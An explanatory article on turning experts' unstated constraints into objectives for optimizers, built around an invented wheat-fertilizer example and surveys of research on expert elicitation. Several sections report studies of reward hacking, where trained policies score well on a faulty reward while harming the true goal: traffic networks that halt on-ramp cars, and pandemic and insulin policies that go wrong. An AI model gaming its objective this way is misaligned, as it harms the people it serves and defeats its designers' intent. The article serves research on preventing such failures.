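# Turning domain experts' unwritten constraints into objectives for AI optimizers

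## Why does it matter what experts leave unsaid?

An optimizer searches for the plan that scores highest on an objective somebody has written for it. Mathematical programming works this way, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In specialist fields, the objective is usually based on what experts say they want. An agronomist might list what makes a good season, or a clinician what makes a good course of treatment, and an engineer then turns the list into a formula.

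Experts follow some limits that they have never stated, whether from habit, because the limits seem obvious, or because they are hard to put into words. These limits are called tacit constraints. A human assistant who knew the trade would follow most of them without being told, but an optimizer ranks plans only by its objective, so it follows them only by chance. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get experts to state these constraints and to write them into objectives. Hospitals and farms have meanwhile seen the effects of leaving them out.

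### An invented example: fertilizing wheat

The wheat field that follows is invented, and its figures are per hectare. An optimizer has to decide when to spread nitrogen fertilizer over one season. Each week it receives the *state*, meaning whatever it can observe of the situation: the growth stage of the crop, the moisture of the soil, the nitrogen spread so far. It then takes an *action*, which here means spreading some amount of nitrogen or none. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step, and the optimizer looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of those scores. Over the whole season the scores for this field add up to

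reward = yield − 2 × nitrogen

with both quantities in kilograms. Yield and nitrogen are the *features*, the measured quantities that enter the reward. Each has a *weight*, which fixes how much one unit counts. Yield has a weight of 1 and nitrogen a weight of −2, on the reasoning that a kilogram of fertilizer costs about as much as two kilograms of wheat bring in. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, use the same ratio in a research optimizer for Dutch winter wheat, though they also charge for each fertilizing trip and cap the season's nitrogen.

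The optimizer compares two plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer passes | 4 | 11 |
| Yield (kg) | 9,000 | 9,200 |
| Nitrogen (kg) | 180 | 190 |
| Reward | 9,000 − 360 = 8,640 | 9,200 − 380 = 8,820 |

Plan B scores 180 higher, but no farmer would use it. It sends a tractor across the field seven more times for 200 kg of grain, and each trip takes a driver's time, burns diesel and compacts the soil. The search worked perfectly, but the formula doesn't include the number of passes, so the optimizer will add any number of them to gain one more kilogram of reward.

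The agronomist could fix the formula with a penalty or a constraint. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward, such as a set number of kilograms for each pass, and a large enough gain in yield can still outweigh it. A *constraint* is separate from the reward and rules out, for example, every plan with more than five passes, whatever the yield.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a simple check for gaps like this one. Any reward function ranks all possible courses of events from best to worst, and the people concerned should agree with the ranking. The wheat formula fails this check because it ranks B above A, while the farmer prefers A. Knox and his co-workers ran the same check on published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking place.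 Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the drive that crashed the higher score, typically because points for progress outweighed a single deduction for the collision. In the simplest version, four steps of progress at +1 each and a crash at −1 add up to +3, compared with 0 for staying parked.

Those designers had included a deduction for crashes but set it too low, so naming a limit does not guarantee that the optimizer will stay within it. Designers mostly find such errors by watching what the system does. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners that Knox reports, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, repeatedly training the system, observing its behaviour and adjusting the reward. This method reveals a missing limit only if the system breaks it while someone is watching.

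### Four reasons for silence

Experts leave constraints unsaid for different reasons, and the reason affects how one might elicit the constraint. The cases below are examples.

- Some limits seem too obvious to mention. Nobody tells a colleague not to drive over a wheat field eleven times, because no colleague would propose it.
- Some the expert recognizes by eye or feel. A farmer judges from a handful of soil whether the ground will carry a tractor. A nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before any figure on the chart moves.
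- Some depend on circumstances. Four passes may be a sensible ceiling in an ordinary year, and a fifth may be right after heavy rain has washed nitrogen out of the soil. Asked for the rule, the expert gives the ordinary-year version or answers that it depends.
- Some are awkward to admit. A grower may turn down a plan because he still owes the contractor money, and a doctor may avoid a treatment that the night staff handle badly.

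One limit can belong to several of these groups. For example, a limit on passes may start as an obvious one and turn out to depend on the weather as well.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of knowledge that people cannot put into words. He wrote of "tacit knowing" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot explain how. Polanyi held that learners may need explicit rules to acquire a skill but can do without them once they are expert. This would explain why experienced practitioners sometimes state the rules of their trade less well than recent students do.

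The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it goes unstated. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe but haven't made the effort to. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. The people who have it can't describe it, though scientists might in principle be able to. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the sense of what is proper to say in a language, and Collins saw no way to make it explicit. He had seen physicists struggle to pass on tacit knowledge. For a long time, Western laboratories failed to reproduce measurements on sapphire that a Moscow group had been making for twenty years, and they came to doubt the Russian results. The doubts lasted until the two sides made the measurements together.

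Collins's division fits the four groups fairly well. Obvious and awkward limits are mostly relational, so experts may state them if asked the right question or if they trust the person asking. Limits that experts know by eye or feel are somatic. Circumstantial limits are harder to place because part of the skill is knowing when colleagues would accept an exception, which is close to what Collins called collective knowledge.

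### Why a missing feature does more harm than a rough weight

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which an objective that contains most of what matters can fail to give most of the benefit.

In this model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives the optimizer a *proxy*, an objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The optimizer then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

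Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process had settled while some unmentioned attribute was still above its floor. The optimizer could then lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy mentions. This would raise the proxy, so the process had not settled.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable, and the second theorem gives the condition under which it is disastrous. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility to that level or below if the floor of even one unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the possible states above any given utility form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible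 or undesirable. This is usually because of diminishing returns, with each further unit of one good adding less and taking more from the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the plain sum of the four, and the resource limit is that their squares may add up to no more than 100. The same set-up allows a comparison that the two authors do not make, between leaving an attribute out and weighting one badly. With a floor of zero under every attribute, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

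| Weights in the proxy | Where the optimizer stops | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 (one weight doubled) | 7.6, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8 | 18.9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (one attribute missing) | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (two attributes missing) | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 (one weight tenfold) | 9.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 12.8 |

Doubling a weight loses about 5% of the achievable utility, dropping one attribute loses 13%, and a tenfold error in a weight loses more than either. But if an attribute has some weight, even a poor one, diminishing returns limit how much of it the optimizer will give up, because further cuts eventually reduce the proxy's value more than the freed resources increase it. An attribute with no weight lacks this protection. The floor of zero also makes the loss from incomplete proxies look smaller. If diversity could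 fall far lower, and each reduction freed more resources, the loss would be unlimited.

This argument depends heavily on its assumptions, and each can fail. Attributes do not always compete. If plan A had also had the higher yield, leaving the passes unmentioned would not have harmed the farmer. An attribute also often cannot fall very far. A tractor can get onto the land in only so many weeks of a growing season, so even the worst fertilizer plan does limited harm. The theorem also assumes that the optimizer runs to the limit, whereas in the recommendation example true utility rises at first and falls only later.

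Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody changes the objective once the optimizer has started, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two remedies by relaxing this assumption. If the optimizer can hold all unmentioned attributes constant, a gain on a suitably built proxy is a gain in true utility, but the optimizer must then protect attributes that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person can watch and replace the proxy at intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most in the current situation. That works if the world changes slowly enough for the person to react and if the optimizer reduces an unmentioned attribute only when doing so raises a mentioned one. Without the second condition, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the optimizer off at once. In theory, the two remedies together lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that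 writing an objective should be a continuing exchange between person and machine.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases of *reward hacking*, where a system scores well on the written reward and badly on the intended one, have been benign, and that designers can typically repair the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will do worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance, which is useless but lacks the competence to do much damage. To write a safe objective under those conditions, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. No fertilizer planner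 approaches the extremes the theorem covers, but greater capability raises the risk there too, since a weak search might never have found plan B.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

If experts cannot write everything down, the optimizer might treat what they did write more cautiously. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes treating a written reward function only as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

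"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward function does not mention, and drives straight in because it follows that function literally. A reward function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's test maps, so her choice of reward function gives no information about lava. The robot should therefore consider it equally likely that she wants it to avoid lava and that she doesn't mind it crossing.

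The formal version assumes that designers are roughly competent. The probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × intended reward of the behaviour it produces in the test environment)

where β expresses how good at the job one takes the designer to be. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible *intended* reward, given the written one. The robot then draws a sample of likely intended rewards and picks the route that does best under the worst of them.

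In the wheat field example, suppose the agronomist had tried her formula only on plans with three to five passes, and it had picked sensible ones. Penalties of 0 kg and 50 kg per pass might both be consistent with those results. Plan A scores 8,640 with no penalty and 8,440 with the 50 kg penalty, while plan B scores 8,820 and 8,270. A planner that compares worst cases chooses plan A, because 8,440 is higher than 8,270, even though nobody has specified a penalty for passes.

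Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. The cautious robot touched lava in a far smaller share of runs than the literal one, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the designer defined her reward using a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as target. The cautious robot did worse because it had a harder inference to make. It had to match behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a reward that was a weighted sum of features, although the labels were not a linear function of those features.

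A cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would miss an unexpected pot of gold as well as avoid a lava field. The 2017 method also handled only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and its tests involved no human designers. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them as independent evidence about a single intention. Another follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), drops the restriction to weighted sums and requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible intended rewards be feasible.

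All these versions still assume that the written reward works well where its author tried it out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that this assumption is often false. If the agronomist's formula recommends eleven passes on the very field she wrote it for, inverse reward design starts from the mistaken assumption that the formula works well there.

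### Experiments with faulty rewards

By 2022 researchers had collected many anecdotes of reward hacking but few controlled comparisons. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran some in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained programs on nine faulty rewards across four simulators (road traffic, pandemic policy, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes) and scored the results by a separate "true" reward. They also varied how powerful the programs were, mainly by changing the size of the neural network.

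Five of the nine faulty rewards led to policies that did badly on the true reward. Four of the nine were imprecise, with the right considerations but the wrong weights, and one of these failed. Another four used a different measure from the one intended or left a consideration out, and three of those failed. The only reward that measured the right thing over too small an area also failed. One of the failures was a pure omission. The pandemic reward covered health and the economy but ignored the political cost of restrictions, and the larger networks imposed lockdowns before the public could see any sign of infection. These results are consistent with the theorem, but nine cases that the experimenters built themselves cannot establish a rate, and a larger error in the weights might have changed the count.

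More powerful programs often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one, and in four of the five failures the change was sudden. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the written reward was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars gently from the on-ramp, so a designer who tested only those networks would not have noticed the flaw in the reward. Networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the ramp altogether. This raised the average speed by letting highway traffic flow freely, but the cars on the ramp never finished their commutes.

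In the insulin task, the written reward measured the medical risk from unhealthy glucose levels. Pan and colleagues used the expected cost of treatment, which a poorer patient might care about, as the true reward. They priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350, about the same as 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the patient, and many clinicians would prefer the larger networks' plans.

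*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses this case. In its version of the same simulator, the written reward emphasizes the cost of insulin and the true reward is the patient's health. The result was much starker. The ordinary dosing policy they started with scored −72.6 thousand on health, while a policy trained on the written reward alone scored −599 thousand, about eight times worse.

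They also offered an explanation of why sensible people write such rewards. Under ordinary behaviour the written reward and the true one rise and fall together, so the written one looks like a fair summary. Optimization then leads the system into situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches, where the correlation breaks down. Pan and colleagues had already noticed that reward hacking occurred even where the two rewards were strongly correlated. On this account, reward hacking means doing worse on the true reward than the ordinary policy did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

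Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour, with a smaller penalty where the correlation is stronger. The results depend heavily on what the penalty measures. When it compared individual doses with the usual ones, the insulin policy did no better than the ordinary policy, at about −73 to −75 thousand. Repeated doses only slightly below normal had carried the simulated patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. When the penalty also compared the conditions in which the patient ended up, the score improved to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. Ordinary practice can therefore stand in for limits that nobody has stated, provided that it was reasonably good and somebody has a record of it.

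Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to repair the written reward instead. Their method keeps the expert's formula and adds a correction learned from comparisons between the optimizer's behaviour and a reference policy's. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and in a small tomato-watering puzzle, the repaired rewards led to policies that outperformed the reference. However, a computer made the comparisons using the true reward, so no clinician or traffic engineer had to express a tacit constraint by judging behaviour. In the insulin simulator, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again, which suggests that the repaired reward still had gaps.

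## How much of what they know can experts put into words?

In the simulator experiments, the researchers had a "true" reward to compare behaviour with. On a farm or a hospital ward, the nearest equivalent is what the experts know, and the simplest way to learn it is to ask them. Asking takes little effort and can happen before an optimizer has made any mistakes, but it works only if experts know what guides their decisions and can report it. Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1960s and found that people describe some parts of their judgement well and omit others without noticing.

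### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best, and they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

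On this account, people explain a choice by working out what could plausibly have caused it, much as a stranger would, rather than by remembering how they made it. In one test, experimenters varied the details that participants received about a person. The participants judged the person on four qualities, then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had only a brief description of the details guessed at the same influences. For judgements of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations lay between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did no better or worse.

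Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also expected people to report accurately when their trade had explicitly taught them which signs should lead to which judgement. An agronomist who learned to time nitrogen by growth stage will report that rule correctly, even if she cannot observe her own thinking. Her reports are less reliable on influences that no textbook mentions. Nisbett and Wilson thought people were especially likely to overlook the effects of context and of things that did not happen. Experts may therefore overlook their own tacit constraints, which often show only in what they did not do.

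*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as considering only one attribute. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all the choices, which suggests some real introspection. Older studies probably underestimated people's self-knowledge, because researchers had assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, and only 40% of these participants did.

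The participants were members of the public making everyday choices, and they were given a list of the nine attributes. People who can weigh the attributes on a list may still fail to name one that is missing from it.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (Sullivan et al., 2014) measured how much experts leave out when they have to produce a list of steps themselves. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of techniques, mostly interviews, for finding the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway. Three experts taught it on video and then took part in cognitive task analysis interviews. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons to help compile a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, and compared the teaching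 with the list.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out in teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained *how* to carry out only 13% of the actions on the list. In the interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 after prompting, which left about a third of the list unmentioned.

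The percentages are rough because they come from three experts and one short procedure. The list also came from surgeons, so it would lack any step that all of them took for granted, and some of the omissions may have been real differences in practice. Still, an optimizer most needs the decision steps, because they specify when to act and when to hold back. The recovered knowledge also seems to be useful to learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which instruction based on cognitive task analysis had a large effect, nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

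### Stated weights and fitted weights

Instead of asking experts what matters to them, a researcher can give them many cases to judge and calculate which weights best reproduce their judgements. Psychologists call this *policy capturing*. Suppose the agronomist rates four plans for the wheat field out of 100:

| Yield (kg) | Nitrogen (kg) | Passes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 180 | 4 | 70 |
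| 9,500 | 180 | 4 | 80 |
| 9,000 | 230 | 4 | 68 |
| 9,000 | 180 | 8 | 66 |

An extra 500 kg of grain adds 10 points, so a point is worth 50 kg. An extra 50 kg of nitrogen subtracts 2 points, equivalent to 100 kg of grain, which gives the familiar weight of −2. Four extra passes subtract 4 points, so each pass has a weight of −50 kg. With that weight, plan A again beats plan B, even if the agronomist has never said that passes matter. Real experts are less consistent, so researchers need many more cases and use regression or a similar method to find the weights.

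In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) applied the idea to two stockbrokers. Broker A named 11 factors as the minimum he needed to recommend a stock. Slovic combined high and low values of these factors into 128 invented companies, and both brokers rated each company on a nine-point scale. The brokers then divided 100 points among the factors according to how much they thought each had counted. On one measure of importance, Broker A's points came very close to his fitted weights, and Broker B's were less accurate. On another measure, both brokers were far off. Broker A had given an elaborate reason for including each factor, yet several had no significant influence on his ratings.

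The analysis also found rules that depended on circumstances. Broker A took rising sales volume as a good sign when a stock's price was rising and as a bad sign when it was falling. When Slovic showed him a graph of this pattern, he explained that a price falling on high volume means everyone is selling. An interviewer could similarly show an agronomist fitted patterns and ask about exceptions she had not mentioned, though her explanation might be a plausible theory she came up with only after seeing the pattern.

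Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research in 1971, when most of it concerned clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson report that every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights experts stated and the weights fitted to their judgements, though almost all found some agreement too. They attributed the agreement to professional training and proposed checking this by also asking experts what weights an average colleague would use. If those weights predict an expert's judgements as well as her own stated weights do, she may only be repeating what she was taught.

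Dawes (1979) concluded in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. In another, a formula fitted to each clinical psychologist's own diagnoses outperformed the psychologist for 26 of the 29 psychologists, probably because a formula applies its weights consistently.

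Even crude weights can work well. For applicants to a graduate programme, an equally weighted sum of three indicators correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement, although the committee's figure covered only 23 students. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which doubling a weight did less harm than leaving out an attribute. Time with an expert is therefore usually better spent finding missing features than refining weights. But Dawes's argument applies to features that consistently raise or lower the judgement, and many limits involve features whose effect changes direction. For example, more nitrogen helps wheat up to a point, but too much makes the crop fall over.

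Experts may also agree on features that do not serve the goal. Dawes notes that Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested in 1923 using linear models to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* compared features of seed ears with the yields they produced. Length, weight and number of kernel rows were useless for predicting yield, and Wentz concluded that the points on the judges' score card were useful only for shows. An optimizer that copied the judges' criteria perfectly would therefore have selected corn for its appearance rather than its yield.

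### Interview questions that bring out constraints

Several interview methods give experts something more specific to respond to than "What are your rules?" In the *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, the interviewer asks the expert to recount in full a real incident that demanded skill, then draws up a timeline and marks each point at which she could have acted differently. For each point, they discuss what she noticed, which options she rejected and what would have changed her mind. The rejected options reveal constraints, and what would have changed her mind reveals exceptions to them.

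Beth Crandall and a colleague used the method with expert nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses had credited intuition for spotting infections early, but when they went back over particular cases they could name the signs, including some missing from the medical literature. The method depends on memory, though, and people forget details and fill the gaps with plausible inventions.

*Think-aloud protocols* avoid much of this problem because the expert talks while working on a case. The interviewer only reminds her to keep talking, because asking for reasons would invite after-the-fact theories. Slovic describes how Kleinmuntz recorded clinical psychologists and neurologists making diagnoses and turned the recordings into a computer program that simulated their reasoning. The method shows what experts check and in what order, but reveals little about judgements they make at a glance.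 In a story Slovic repeats, a famous radiologist was asked why he took a shadow on an X-ray for a tumour, and he answered, "Because it looks like it!"

*Applied cognitive task analysis*, which Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998, is a shorter procedure for interviewers with no training in psychology. The expert divides a task into three to six steps and marks those that need difficult judgement. The interviewer then asks a set of questions, such as what experienced people notice that others miss and when instrument readings are misleading. Finally, the expert works through a scenario and points out where a beginner would go wrong.

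*Structured hazard analysis* comes from engineering and starts with the actions a system could take. In systems-theoretic process analysis, the version Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to take each action, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. This suits optimizers because the questions cover actions that no expert would consider. An agronomist won't remember anyone driving over a wheat field eleven times, and she wouldn't mention the possibility while thinking aloud. But if asked what would happen if the planner sent the tractor out every week, she can answer at once.

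The invented answers below show what each method might bring out about insulin for a hospital patient and nitrogen for the wheat field.

| Method and question | Clinician's answer | Agronomist's answer | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method: "What would have changed your mind?" | "If she had eaten her lunch, I'd have given the full dose." | "If the rain had washed out the April nitrogen, I'd have gone a fifth time." | Depends on circumstances |
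| Think-aloud: "Please keep talking." | "Glucose is high, but he started steroids yesterday, so I'll check that first." | "The forecast is fine, but the low corner will still be wet." | Checked in passing and easily forgotten |
| Applied cognitive task analysis: "What would a beginner miss?" | "That she's sweating and not quite herself. I'd check her glucose before giving any more." | "How the soil feels. The moisture sensor can say it's dry enough when it isn't." | Recognized by eye or feel |
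| Hazard analysis: "When would repeating this action do harm?" | "When the last dose hasn't finished working." | "Every week. The wheels would ruin the soil." | Too obvious to mention |

None of these questions reliably uncovers a limit that the expert finds awkward to admit. Asking why a sensible colleague might reject the plan may help, because the expert can then mention the night staff or the unpaid contractor without talking about herself.

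Analysts often combine methods. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists observation, think-aloud protocols, cued recall and interviews about critical incidents among the usual ones. The work is slow, and the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two associations of endoscopic surgeons, typically calls for more than 15 experts and allows three to six months. Its interviewers go through an operation step by step and ask about errors, missing information and common reasons for intervening again.

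### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Engineers met this problem on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s when they built *expert systems*, programs that reasoned from if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, for instance, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. *BC Protocol* (2026) recounts that the engineers relied on structured interviews, think-aloud protocols and the critical decision method. Collecting the rules was often harder than building the software that applied them, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called knowledge acquisition its critical bottleneck. Whenever a system gave a wrong answer, the engineers had to go back to the expert, and a new rule could interfere with existing ones. One response was ripple-down rules, a method in which experts add a rule whenever they correct a case the system got wrong.

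Machine learning later removed much of the need to write rules by hand, but researchers still interview experts. *Expert Mind* (2026), a system designed for the energy sector, uses think-aloud sessions and structured interviews to fill a searchable store of expert knowledge. *BC Protocol* proposes a structured dialogue between two experts to produce written reasoning for training language models.

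### Language models as interviewers

A language model can question any number of experts at little cost, so it might ease the bottleneck. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues described *generative active task elicitation*, in which a model asks a user open questions or invents borderline cases for the user to judge, then predicts what the user would want in new cases. They tried it with members of the public on article recommendations, moral questions and rules for valid email addresses. Users' answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled, and users said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

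The gain did not extend to moral questions, as Su, Liu and Hu (2026) note in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. In their own experiment, 46 adults spent about an hour typing answers to a model's questions. The model asked ten open questions on set psychological themes, then three to five follow-ups based on the replies. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict those answers.

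| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

For the 26 participants who answered both kinds of follow-up, the tailored questions gave 40.2% and the four fixed questions gave 39.4%, which is not a reliable difference. A second model examined 453 wrong predictions and, in 85% of them, found no passage in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did raise the rate of correct guesses at a participant's Myers-Briggs personality type from 33% to 54%.

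Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules by which they decide. They did not interview participants as experts or ask them about the dilemmas. But a similar interview with a farmer, about her character and values, would probably also miss the limit on passes. The critical decision method avoids this by asking about particular decisions.

Other systems ask people about their work. In *Data Therapist* (2025), a model questions specialists about their data so that visualization designers can use the specialists' knowledge. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes an agent that asks people what they need from new software, guided by a structured account of how good interviewers work. The system in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) adapts its questions to how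 much the person seems to know, and completed 246 interviews about using language models at work. Its evaluation included participants' ratings of the interview and checks for repeated questions, but neither measures how much the participants left unsaid.

*LLMREI* (2025), which describes another automated interviewer of this kind, warns that models may invent requirements when they summarize an interview. A text-based interviewer also misses tone of voice and facial expression. That is a serious loss when asking about tacit constraints, because an expert who pauses before saying "four passes, normally" has probably just thought of an exception.

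Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used a model to study what experts did instead of interviewing them. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared these with a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors.

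They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one of the guides or none, and had them reply to five pupils' mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. Without guidance, the novices scored an estimated 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale of usefulness and caring. The interview-based framework reduced the gap to 0.43, and the model's guidance eliminated it (−0.09).

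The paper's title claims more than this result supports. The gain over the interview-based framework came mainly from warmer replies, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The model's guidance told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, whereas the framework offered encouragement as one of ten strategies, so part of the advantage may have come from clearer instructions. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tutoring tips from a university website did about as well overall as the guidance drawn from experts, though the expert guidance produced more useful replies. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and its overall scores correlated 0.71 with those of eight experienced tutors. Results with two newer models were similar, but the interview-based framework worked better with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model.

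Cho and colleagues did not test whether the model could find limits the experts had never mentioned. A more direct test would be to repeat the cricothyrotomy study with a language model as the interviewer and count the steps it recovers.

### Expertise that may not go into words

Some writers think that better questions will never be enough. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, draws on Polanyi and on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that advanced skill is intuitive and does not consist of rules. Yuan argues that experts interpret a situation through their professional and personal commitments, such as to efficiency or to craftsmanship. These commitments pull against one another, and over time the expert settles the conflicts into stable values that guide action. In symbols,

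A = h(g(f(C, I)))

where C is the constraints of the situation and I the expert's commitments. The function f gives the tensions between them, g the values that result, and h the action A. Two experts can therefore face the same constraints and act differently, or act alike for different reasons, so Yuan holds that behaviour alone cannot reveal how an expert thinks.

In the wheat field, two farmers may both stop at four passes, one to protect the soil and the other to save diesel. When the ground freezes hard, the first might accept a fifth pass, but the second would still refuse. An optimizer that had learned only the four-pass limit, and not the farmer's reason for it, could wrongly rule out a fifth pass for the first farmer.

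However, Yuan's model is a conceptual proposal, and an optimizer does not need a full account of a farmer's identity to respect her limits. One more question, about frozen ground, would distinguish these two. An expert's failure to state something also does not prove that nobody can. The neonatal nurses found words for what they had called intuition, and an instrument that measures soil strength can replace part of what a farmer feels in her hand. Exceptions that depend on what colleagues would find reasonable are harder to state, because nobody can list them in advance. Even so, an agronomist who cannot say what makes ground too soft can usually say which of two fields she would rather drive on, and researchers can learn weights from such comparisons.

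## Can experts' trade-offs be learned from their choices between outcomes?

In *preference elicitation*, a researcher infers an expert's weights from her choices between outcomes or plans. She picks the one she prefers from each pair, without naming a weight or giving a reason. Psychological experiments suggest that people make such comparisons more easily and consistently than they score single items on an absolute scale. A choice carries less information than a rating out of 100, though, because it shows which plan the expert prefers but not by how much. The researcher therefore needs either many comparisons or well-chosen ones.

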